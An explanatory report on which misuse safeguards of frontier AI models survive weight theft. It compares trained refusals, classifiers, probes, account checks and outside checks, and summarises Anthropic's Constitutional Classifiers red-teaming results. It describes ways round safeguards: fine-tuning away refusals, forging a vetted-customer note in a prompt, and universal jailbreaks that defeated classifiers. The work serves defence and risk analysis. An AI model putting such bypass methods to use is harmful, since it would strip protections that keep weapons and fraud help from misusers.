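# Which misuse safeguards are lost and which survive when frontier AI model weights are stolen

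## How a closed model is protected and what a thief takes

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Its developer usually protects it with misuse safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using it to build weapons, break into computer networks or commit fraud. Some safeguards are trained into the model. Others are separate programs, rules and staff around it, and a few belong to institutions outside the AI industry, such as companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. A thief who steals the model takes its weights, a file of numbers, so the theft does not affect all the safeguards in the same way.

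### Weights and the service around them

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units, with connections running from each layer to the next. A unit multiplies each of its inputs, x₁ to xₙ, by the strength of the connection that brought it, w₁ to wₙ. It then adds up the products and a constant b, and sends on the result f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where f is a fixed, simple function. The w's are the weights, and people usually count b among them. Training sets their values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the network's mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The weights end up holding everything the model has learned, including chemistry, French, programming and the habit of refusing certain requests.

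The same experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A resulting model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a drive sold in ordinary electronics shops.

To get an answer out of the file, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers and calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This requires the weights, a description of how the layers fit together, software to do the arithmetic and enough suitable chips. It doesn't require the developer's permission or any contact with the developer's computers. A thief who took only the weights would still need the description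 and the software, but a developer has to keep both close to the weights to run the model. People already run open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, independently of the developer on their own or rented machines. The developers of these models publish the weights for anyone to download.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's file and runs it on computers under the developer's control. A user types into a website, or a customer's program sends text through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another. Users see the model's answers but never the numbers that make up the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take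 home, while others control your dealings with it.

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Someone who stole GPT-5's weights would have the model but not the ChatGPT system.

### The layers of protection

Before training begins, developers can use pretraining filtering to remove dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, from the training text so that the model never learns it. Later, in refusal training, they show the model examples of good conduct and reward answers that human raters approve, until it declines to help with, for example, a weapon. They also attack the model themselves and train it to withstand those attacks. Unlearning is further training meant to suppress knowledge the model already has. These methods all shape the weights, so the safeguards they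 produce, called weight-side safeguards, are part of any copy of the file.

The developer's other protections are deployment-side safeguards, which are added to the model and work only while the developer's own software or staff handle the traffic. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, on what role to play and what to avoid, that the software places before each conversation. A blocking classifier is a separate system that reads inputs, outputs or whole exchanges and stops those it classifies as harmful. An activation probe is a small detector that reads the model's internal states while it runs. When a classifier blocks a strong model, some services have a weaker one, the fallback model, answer instead.

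Several layers concern the customer more than the text. A usage policy lists the forbidden uses, and customers agree to it when they sign up. Account vetting means that the developer checks who a customer is before giving them access to some or all of the model's abilities. Rate limits cap how many requests one account can send in a given time, which slows down anyone who wants answers in bulk. Monitoring means reviewing traffic for signs of misuse, and it can lead to a ban. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned and reported accounts after it found uses of Claude that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. A developer can monitor traffic without storing its customers' conversations. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards product combines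 automated monitoring with zero data retention.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 combined many of these layers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judged it the most capable model at the time on individual cyber tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI still released a version to the general public, relying on refusals of worrying cyber requests from ordinary users, a "Trusted Access" programme that let vetted users make such requests, monitoring, and bans for accounts that showed too many warning signs.

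Outside checks are obstacles to harm that depend on neither the model nor its developer. A company that makes synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whether or not an AI model was involved. A bank can require a second proof of identity at login regardless of which program wrote the fraudulent e-mail.

### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and helpful-only models

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have prevented. It changes only the input, not the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowd-sourcing effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. A universal jailbreak is more serious because a single strategy gets answers to most or all forbidden requests in a field. AISI found one for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had dealt with the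 problem, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, and Transformer complained that the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. The developer of a closed model can still respond to a jailbreak by changing a filter for every user at once or closing an account.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a chosen set of examples. It costs much less than the original training and usually has an ordinary purpose. For example, a medical company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers also use fine-tuning to train models to refuse certain requests, and anyone who has the weights can use it to undo those refusals. Some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but their customers do not receive the weights. Altering a model's weights or internal workings after training is generally called tampering.

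A helpful-only model is a version without harmlessness training, which developers use to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Developers don't sell this version, but its file can be copied like any other. A thief who took it instead of the public version would have no trained refusals to remove and little need for a jailbreak.

A stolen model may keep some of its safeguards, depending on which layers its developer used and how well those inside the file stand up to a thief who is free to edit it. Cappos calls the safeguards of open-weight models "effectively meaningless". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Stolen closed models could be less protected because a company that plans to publish its weights knows that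 strangers will tamper with them and can prepare the model for it, while a company that plans to keep its weights private may have put most of its effort into safeguards on its servers. But the second company can also filter its training data, in which case the thief gets the filtered model.

### Theft, unauthorised use and distillation

Journalists and legislators often call a model "stolen" or "leaked" when no one has taken or released its weights. They use these words for two other events, which affect the safeguards very differently from weight theft.

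| Event | What the outsider gets | Where the model then runs | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | An exact copy of the model | On hardware the thief controls | No |
| Unauthorised use of the service | Answers from the original model | On the servers that already ran it | Yes, once it notices |
| Distillation | A different model, trained on the original's answers | On the imitator's hardware | Only while the imitator is still collecting answers |

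In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic had opened it only to a small group of large companies. According to Anthropic's statement in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had detected no compromise of its own systems. On Anthropic's account, the intruders could use the model but did not get a copy of it, although Transformer called the episode a leak. The control over who could log in had failed, which is serious for a model with this ability, but Anthropic could still close the route and inspect what had passed through it.

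Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the practice is disputed when a company uses a rival's model as the teacher without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. Distillation on this scale has to get past account checks and rate limits. Much less data can be enough, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones.

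Unlike a stolen copy, the student has its own weights and gains only as much of the teacher's ability as the collected answers convey. Its training material excludes anything the teacher's refusals and classifiers held back. However, the teacher's developer has no control over the finished student, which has only the safeguards its makers chose to add.

Politicians in Washington have tended to treat distillation and the theft of weights as the same thing. The draft Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is aimed at "improper query-and-copy techniques", meaning distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* noted that in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, both described distillation as "stealing".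 How much distillation has achieved is also in dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November 2026, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Transformer had pointed out in the summer that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the ability of Kimi K3, the company's strongest model, comes from distillation and how much from its own engineers. This dispute concerns copied answers and has little bearing on how often anyone has stolen weights.

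### The record of thefts and leaks

Model weights have rarely been stolen, as far as the public record shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented thefts as of December 2025. In the autumn of 2026, the Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights (Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the agency's French translation of her story). The two accounts differ slightly, and the difference may depend partly on whether leaks are counted.

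Two well-known leaks seem to have required no break-in, because the developer had already shared the weights with people it trusted. In March 2023, when Meta was giving the weights of LLaMA only to approved researchers, somebody posted them on a public forum, and copies spread from there. In January 2024, a version of an older model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

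So short a list offers little reassurance, because the public record holds only what companies both noticed and disclosed, and a victim may never notice that a file was copied, since the original stays in place. Members of Congress have been asking companies for more information. In April 2026, nine letters went to AI companies with questions that included whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). On 30 September, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. Alper received no immediate reply from any of the companies.

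*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes model weights as the product of billions of dollars in research and development and as priority targets for state intelligence services. The experts consulted for the paper consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI capabilities, and they ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top security priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which does not have that commercial interest, raises a similar concern. It says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, that others have made no public commitment, and that the data centres holding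 the weights may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

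## How to tell where a safeguard sits

Once an attacker has copied the weights out of a data centre, we can sort the developer's safeguards by asking two questions. The copying question is whether a safeguard still works when someone runs the file on a disconnected machine with ordinary software, meaning the kind of general-purpose program people use to run open-weight models. Disconnecting the machine rules out any check that has to reach the developer's servers. The tampering question is whether the safeguard still works after the new holder has changed the weights.

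### Copying and tampering

Deployment-side safeguards do not survive copying. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists three: identity checks on customers, restrictions on what may pass through the API, and oversight of where and how customers deploy the model. All three require the developer to control the interface between the user and the model. The framework was written for companies that publish weights on purpose, such as the Chinese developer Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it. The point also applies to theft, because a stolen file runs the same way as a downloaded one.

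Weight-side safeguards survive copying. A model uses the same weights to produce a trained refusal as any other answer, so an exact copy will refuse a given text as often as the original does. Whether tampering removes the refusals depends partly on who has the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Such users would get much the same refusals from a stolen copy as from the original.

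Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, who don't change the weights but may try published jailbreaks; skilled developers with modest hardware; professional engineering teams; and actors whose resources match those of the model's developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to ordinary users, who can run it as it is. Anyone assessing whether a safeguard can withstand tampering therefore has to assume the skills of the most capable person who might handle the file, even if the person who finally misuses the model could never have altered it.

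The answer is also a matter of degree. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous. A safeguard that "survives tampering" is therefore one that takes a lot of work to defeat. Their test for whether a safeguard is worth studying is close to the two questions. It must apply to open-weight releases, and users must not be able to disable it trivially, which rules out output filters. This test is enough for choosing research problems, but it doesn't distinguish a thief who only runs the file from one who edits it.

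Outside checks are a third class of safeguard, and copying or tampering with the weights does not remove them. Tse and colleagues count mandatory DNA-sequence checks, stronger cybersecurity and public education about misinformation as parts of "societal resilience", a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also mentions resilience as a line of research for open-weight models, whose users can remove refusals by fine-tuning. These checks remain in place after a theft, but more depends on them because people using the stolen model no longer face the developer's filters and account checks first.

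Developers' labels are a poor guide to where a safeguard sits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, divides protections into security mitigations, which keep the weights from getting out, and deployment mitigations, which manage access to a dangerous capability or prevent its expression. A blocking classifier and a trained refusal both prevent expression, but only the refusal is in the weights. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups data filtering, unlearning and distillation as methods that limit what a model knows or can do. All three work on the weights or the training process, so their effects are copied with the finished model, but the category doesn't show how well each would withstand tampering.

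### Hard cases

A system prompt is text stored on the developer's server, separate from the model's weights, although it shapes every answer a customer sees. The stolen weights run without it, and a thief who has also copied the prompt can omit or replace it. The loss is greatest for rules that the developer put in the prompt but did not also train the model to follow.

A usage policy can exist both as a contract and as trained behaviour in the model's weights. The contract does not deter someone who has no account to lose. If the developer has also trained the model to follow the policy, that behaviour survives copying, though it can be tampered with like any other trained refusal. Some services answer vetted customers on subjects they refuse to discuss with everyone else. If the model has learned to recognise vetted customers from a note in its prompt, whoever runs the stolen copy can write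 that note and get the same answers.

The activation probe is harder to place because it reads the model's internal states. However, its weights are separate from the model's, and the developer's software has to pass it those states and act on its result. Ordinary software for running models does neither. The stolen copy still produces the states that would have set off the probe, but nothing reads them. If the developer used the probe to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should examine, the thief's machine lacks both the probe and the classifier.

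The classifier and software that route requests to a fallback model run on the developer's server. Without them, a stolen strong model handles every request itself, even though the fallback model may have excellent refusal training in its own weights. Stealing the fallback model too would not restore the safeguard, because the thief has no reason to send requests to the weaker model.

A classifier stolen along with the model acts only if somebody connects it to the model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues consider such filters valuable additions to an open-weight release, but trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Tse and colleagues see the remaining benefit in preventing accidental misuse, deterring unsophisticated users and giving honest developers a starting point for their own protections. None of these benefits applies to a thief who broke into a data centre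 to get an unrestricted model. The thief may even find the classifier useful to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models, where the developer's monitoring makes them harder to find. A stolen model and its classifier would be closer to the original service than any open-weight substitute, so the theft could also weaken the safeguards still running on that service.

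Keeping knowledge out of a model's pretraining data is a safeguard that survives copying, because the copy lacks the knowledge too. Tse and colleagues argue that a user cannot reactivate a capability that was never there, and they rank pretraining filtering among the most durable defences available. Someone who holds the weights can still try to add the capability by further training. They can also supply the missing information while the model is running, for example through documents or a search tool, without changing the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information supplied this way.

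For such cases, the tampering question has to cover what a model can be brought to learn as well as what it can be brought to reveal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, offer a suitable definition. Let θ′ be the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned them on forbidden material. The attack succeeds only if, on average,

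Perf_F(θ′) > ε_f and Perf_R(θ′) > ε_u.

Here Perf_F measures performance in the forbidden field and Perf_R measures performance on normal tasks. ε_f is the highest Perf_F the defender can accept, and ε_u is the lowest Perf_R at which the model is still usable. An attack that teaches the forbidden subject but ruins the model for everything else therefore doesn't count. The definition also leaves out the model's score in the forbidden field before the attack. A model that scores close to zero when stolen may still learn the forbidden subject quickly.

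Li and colleagues tested this with a small model that had never trained on certain facts about 20 authors. They applied four unlearning methods to suppress the subject further, then fine-tuned each version on other facts about the same authors. One version's score for reproducing the right answers rose from 0.032 to 0.257, and another's from 0.112 to 0.326. Unlearning left the final scores somewhat lower but did not prevent the learning. Facts about authors are easy to teach, so these figures can't be applied to laboratory knowledge. Still, the results show why a low score on a dangerous-knowledge test, taken before any tampering, is weak evidence about what a stolen copy could learn through fine-tuning.

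Whether some safeguards survive a theft depends on which files the thief took. Tse and colleagues describe early work, so far only at small scale, on training a model so that selected capabilities end up in separate modules, which the developer can withhold when publishing the rest. This could protect an open-weight release, but it helps against theft only if the developer deleted the modules or stored them somewhere the thief did not reach. Similarly, distilling a model into a smaller, less capable student does not prevent misuse if the thief takes the original teacher model.

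### Weights stolen in encrypted form

Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can restore the weights. Ordinary software can't run an encrypted model, so a thief without the key has nothing usable, and the other safeguards don't yet matter. But the thief can keep the file in case the key leaks later.

A computer normally has to decrypt model weights to use them, which Gekker and colleagues describe as a window of vulnerability. They recommend closing it with confidential computing, in which the processor runs the model in an isolated area and encrypts its working memory. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof, called attestation, that particular code is running in such an area, and the developer can withhold the decryption key until it receives that proof. Major cloud providers and chip manufacturers already sell the technology. But Gekker and colleagues note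 that even the most advanced installations depend on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them can expose the weights.

Their more ambitious proposal is a secure weight module, a dedicated tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations. Users could send it requests and receive answers, but it would have no command for reading out the weights. Leading firms estimate that resistance to tampering by a state would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years away. Tse and colleagues discuss a related idea for published models, in which the file is public but the key is kept secure in the graphics chips, so that nobody can run or modify the model without authorisation. Developers have not yet demonstrated this approach at the scale of a frontier model.

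Encryption therefore protects all of the model or none of it. A thief who also gets the key, or who takes the decrypted weights from memory, has an unencrypted copy with whatever safeguards training gave it. Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because training an imitation requires only the model's answers.

### The safeguards sorted

Every row of the table except the one on encryption applies to a thief who has a readable copy of the main model's weights. "Already lost" means that the safeguard stopped working when the model left the developer's servers, so the thief doesn't need to tamper with it.

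| Safeguard | Where it sits | Survives copying? | Survives tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining filtering | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Yes | Better than most, but the holder can teach or supply what is missing |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Yes | Doubtful, since the knowledge may only be suppressed |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Yes | Often not |
| Usage policy the model was trained to follow | In the weights | Yes | Often not |
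| Identifying mark trained into the model | In the weights | Yes | Depends on the mark and the effort |
| Capability module kept apart | In a separate file | Only if the thief did not get the module | The holder could try to teach the capability |
| System prompt | Text on the developer's server | No | Already lost |
| Blocking classifier | Separate model on the developer's server | No; a stolen one acts only if the thief connects it | Already lost |
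| Activation probe | Separate detector on the developer's server | No | Already lost |
| Fallback model | Separate model and routing software | No | Already lost |
| Usage policy as a contract | Customer agreement and the staff who enforce it | No | Already lost |
| Account vetting | Developer's sign-up process | No | Already lost |
| Rate limits | Developer's server | No | Already lost |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer's software and staff | No | Already lost |
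| Encryption of the weights | In the file, with the key elsewhere | Yes, while the key is safe | Yes, while the key is safe |
| DNA-order screening | Companies that make DNA | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Second proof of identity at login | Banks and other services | Unaffected | Unaffected |

### The argument that theft removes all protection

People commonly claim that a stolen model has no safeguards left, but some versions of the claim are stronger than others. In 2024, Google DeepMind warned that a release of weights might enable the removal of "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model". Google DeepMind (2025) wrote of "most safeguards" instead when it announced the second version of its framework. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) makes a stronger claim about models that meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, a safety level for models with more dangerous capabilities. It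 says that a leak of such weights would be disastrous unless developers had safety training that was virtually guaranteed never to fail, even against new methods of attack.

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Deployment-side safeguards act only where the developer runs the model.
2. A thief can remove weight-side safeguards cheaply.
3. Removing them leaves the dangerous capability intact.
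4. The thief can run the resulting model.
5. Nothing outside the model prevents the harm.

If the first three premises hold, the thief has a capable model without working safeguards. The conclusion that this leads to actual harm also depends on the last two premises, which people who make the argument often leave unstated. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, for example, goes directly from malicious fine-tuning to an attacker with advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. The argument applies only to the thief and those who receive the copy, because customers of the original service still face its classifiers and account checks.

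Casper and colleagues support the first premise by observing that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate a model whose weights are public. The main objection is that confidential computing lets a developer run a closed model on hardware it doesn't own and keep control of the weights, so its rules can also apply outside its own data centre.

Gekker and colleagues cite research in which relatively few fine-tuning examples were enough to remove a model's safeguards. A critic can answer that fine-tuning the largest models already takes substantial computing power and expertise, and that researchers are working on training methods meant to bring the effort of removal closer to that of full retraining.

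The same research supports the third premise, since the altered models retained their full capabilities. Tse and colleagues add that larger models gain more dangerous capability when their safeguards are removed. But if the developer filtered the dangerous material out before training, removing the refusals gives access only to what the model learned from the remaining data.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a judgement by Nevo and colleagues that stolen weights could let an attacker use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. They limited this to "some (though not all) cases", which may exclude a thief who lacks enough suitable chips, the skill to operate them or the key to an encrypted file.

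The fifth premise has the least to do with AI. One objection to it is that using a model's answer to build a weapon or empty a bank account may require materials, practical skill or access to a defended network, none of which comes with the weights.

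## Blocking classifiers and what they add to refusal training

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its refusal training but not its blocking classifiers, which stay on the developer's servers. The protection lost depends on how many attacks the classifiers blocked that the model alone would have answered. Anthropic measured this in early 2025 by sending the same jailbreaks to a Claude model with and without classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded against refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded with classifiers added.

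### How developers build a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind these figures, describes a method that starts with a written list, called a constitution, of what the system should allow and what it should block. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. The list includes allowed topics so that the classifier doesn't block every question that mentions a chemical.

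A helpful-only model then generates training examples by writing questions for each category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

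The researchers use these examples to fine-tune two language models to give scores. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the main model's answer after every token (a word or word fragment), because users see the text as it is generated and a check at the end would come too late.

Each training example has one label for the whole answer, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, but the output classifier has to make a prediction from the first few words. Training therefore reduces the sum

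L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

Here pₜ is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets how much it counts. At the start of training, pₜ is simply the classifier's current score, sₜ. In use, however, a single high score ends the answer for good, so the researchers gradually switch to the highest score so far:

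pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable.

The developer chooses a threshold score above which the software stops the exchange. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests, such as questions about chemistry homework. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed the refusal rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges. A jailbreak success rate means little without the refusal rate, because a classifier that blocked every exchange would reduce jailbreak success to zero.

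### The 2025 experiment

To compare results with and without classifiers, the researchers automatically generated jailbreak prompts for ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports 10,000 prompts. Sharma and colleagues also describe a held-out set of 5,681, built with methods they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The main model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

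Before the test, the researchers discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests. The 86% success rate therefore covers only attacks already known to work on such a model, and is higher than the rate for jailbreaks in general. Refusal training stopped about one in seven of these attacks, and the classifiers then stopped about 95% of the rest.

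A smaller comparison used a sample of prompts written by people in a red-teaming programme, in which outsiders attacked the system to find its weaknesses. The success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and 14% with refusal training. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Even the helpful-only model's rate was low, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that it no longer gave the answer the graders wanted. Refusal training again stopped only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, close to its share in the synthetic test.

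The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic did not find statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on chemistry questions, so the classifiers affect people with a legitimate interest in chemistry more than other users.

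The red-teaming programme had tested an earlier and much stricter prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to make it answer ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. One report had seemed to, but the researchers traced the result to a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it far too strict to sell.

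The defence did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025, when Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the task in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak.

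Anthropic argues that its demonstration made the attackers' work easier than it would be in practice. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real weapon-builder would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weakness. Both points are fair, but the second applies only if the developer can monitor the traffic, which it cannot do with a stolen copy.

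### How the researchers judged success

In both the synthetic test and the red-teaming programme, the researchers used a helpful-only model's answers to the chosen questions to list the important details for each one. A language model then checked how many of those details an attacker had obtained. The red-teaming programme paid for answers that scored at least half as well as the helpful-only model's. The synthetic test used a lower threshold, a quarter of the topics and at least two harmful ones, so rates from the two tests can't be compared directly.

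The results depend heavily on how much detail an answer must contain to count. Nine reports in the red-teaming programme contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when the requirement was half the detail the unrestricted model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as that model gave, no report had answers to more than five. They also found that some of the highest-scoring answers scored well because they were very long or addressed a softened version of the question, and would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. The stricter count may also understate what participants could have extracted, because they were paid for answers with half the detail and had little reason to go further.

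A full score shows only that an answer resembles what an unrestricted model would have written, and that model's answer may be wrong. The results also cover only a handful of weapons questions in a chat window, so they don't measure how well the same method would stop fraud, or an AI agent carrying out a long series of actions on a computer network.

The 4.4% success rate is not a determined attacker's chance of success, because the researchers prepared the synthetic prompts in advance, whereas a real attacker can read a refusal, change the prompt and try again. At that rate, about 440 of 10,000 prompts work. This may still be good protection, because building a complicated weapon requires many correct answers, and no single method in the synthetic test got answers to all ten questions.

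Sharma and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple model of an N-step process. Their most successful red-teamer had obtained fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of such an answer at each step and only partial information otherwise. If partial information were useless and the steps were independent, the chance of completing all of them would be 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. They do not present this as an estimate. The independence assumption is weak because a universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the others.

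### Adding an activation probe

Anthropic's researchers later found two kinds of attack that got past the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the system judging prompts and answers separately, since a harmful answer can look harmless without the question.

These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, when it was not under attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get poor advice, but the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that someone could find an attack that degrades the answers less.

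The researchers' first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to get past than the two classifiers it replaced, but it used about 50% more computing power. To reduce that, they added a smaller classifier that screened all exchanges and passed about 10% of them to the larger one.

In the final design an activation probe replaces the smaller classifier. While the main model produces an answer, it calculates a large set of internal values for every token. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

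pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b).

ψₜ stands for the model's internal values at token t across all its layers, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe.

The probe needs little computation because it uses results the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion, over 20,000 times as many.

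When the probe's score passes a first threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two scores, in the form they have before conversion into probabilities:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

The software refuses the exchange only if this combined score is too high. Because exceeding the first threshold only triggers a second check, the developer can set it low without annoying many users. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges that got a second check therefore went through.

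Using both scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the combination did better than either. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to refuse requests based on its score alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs using paid red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

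| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
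| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the best-supported of these results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on which measurement of the older design is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. When the researchers rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

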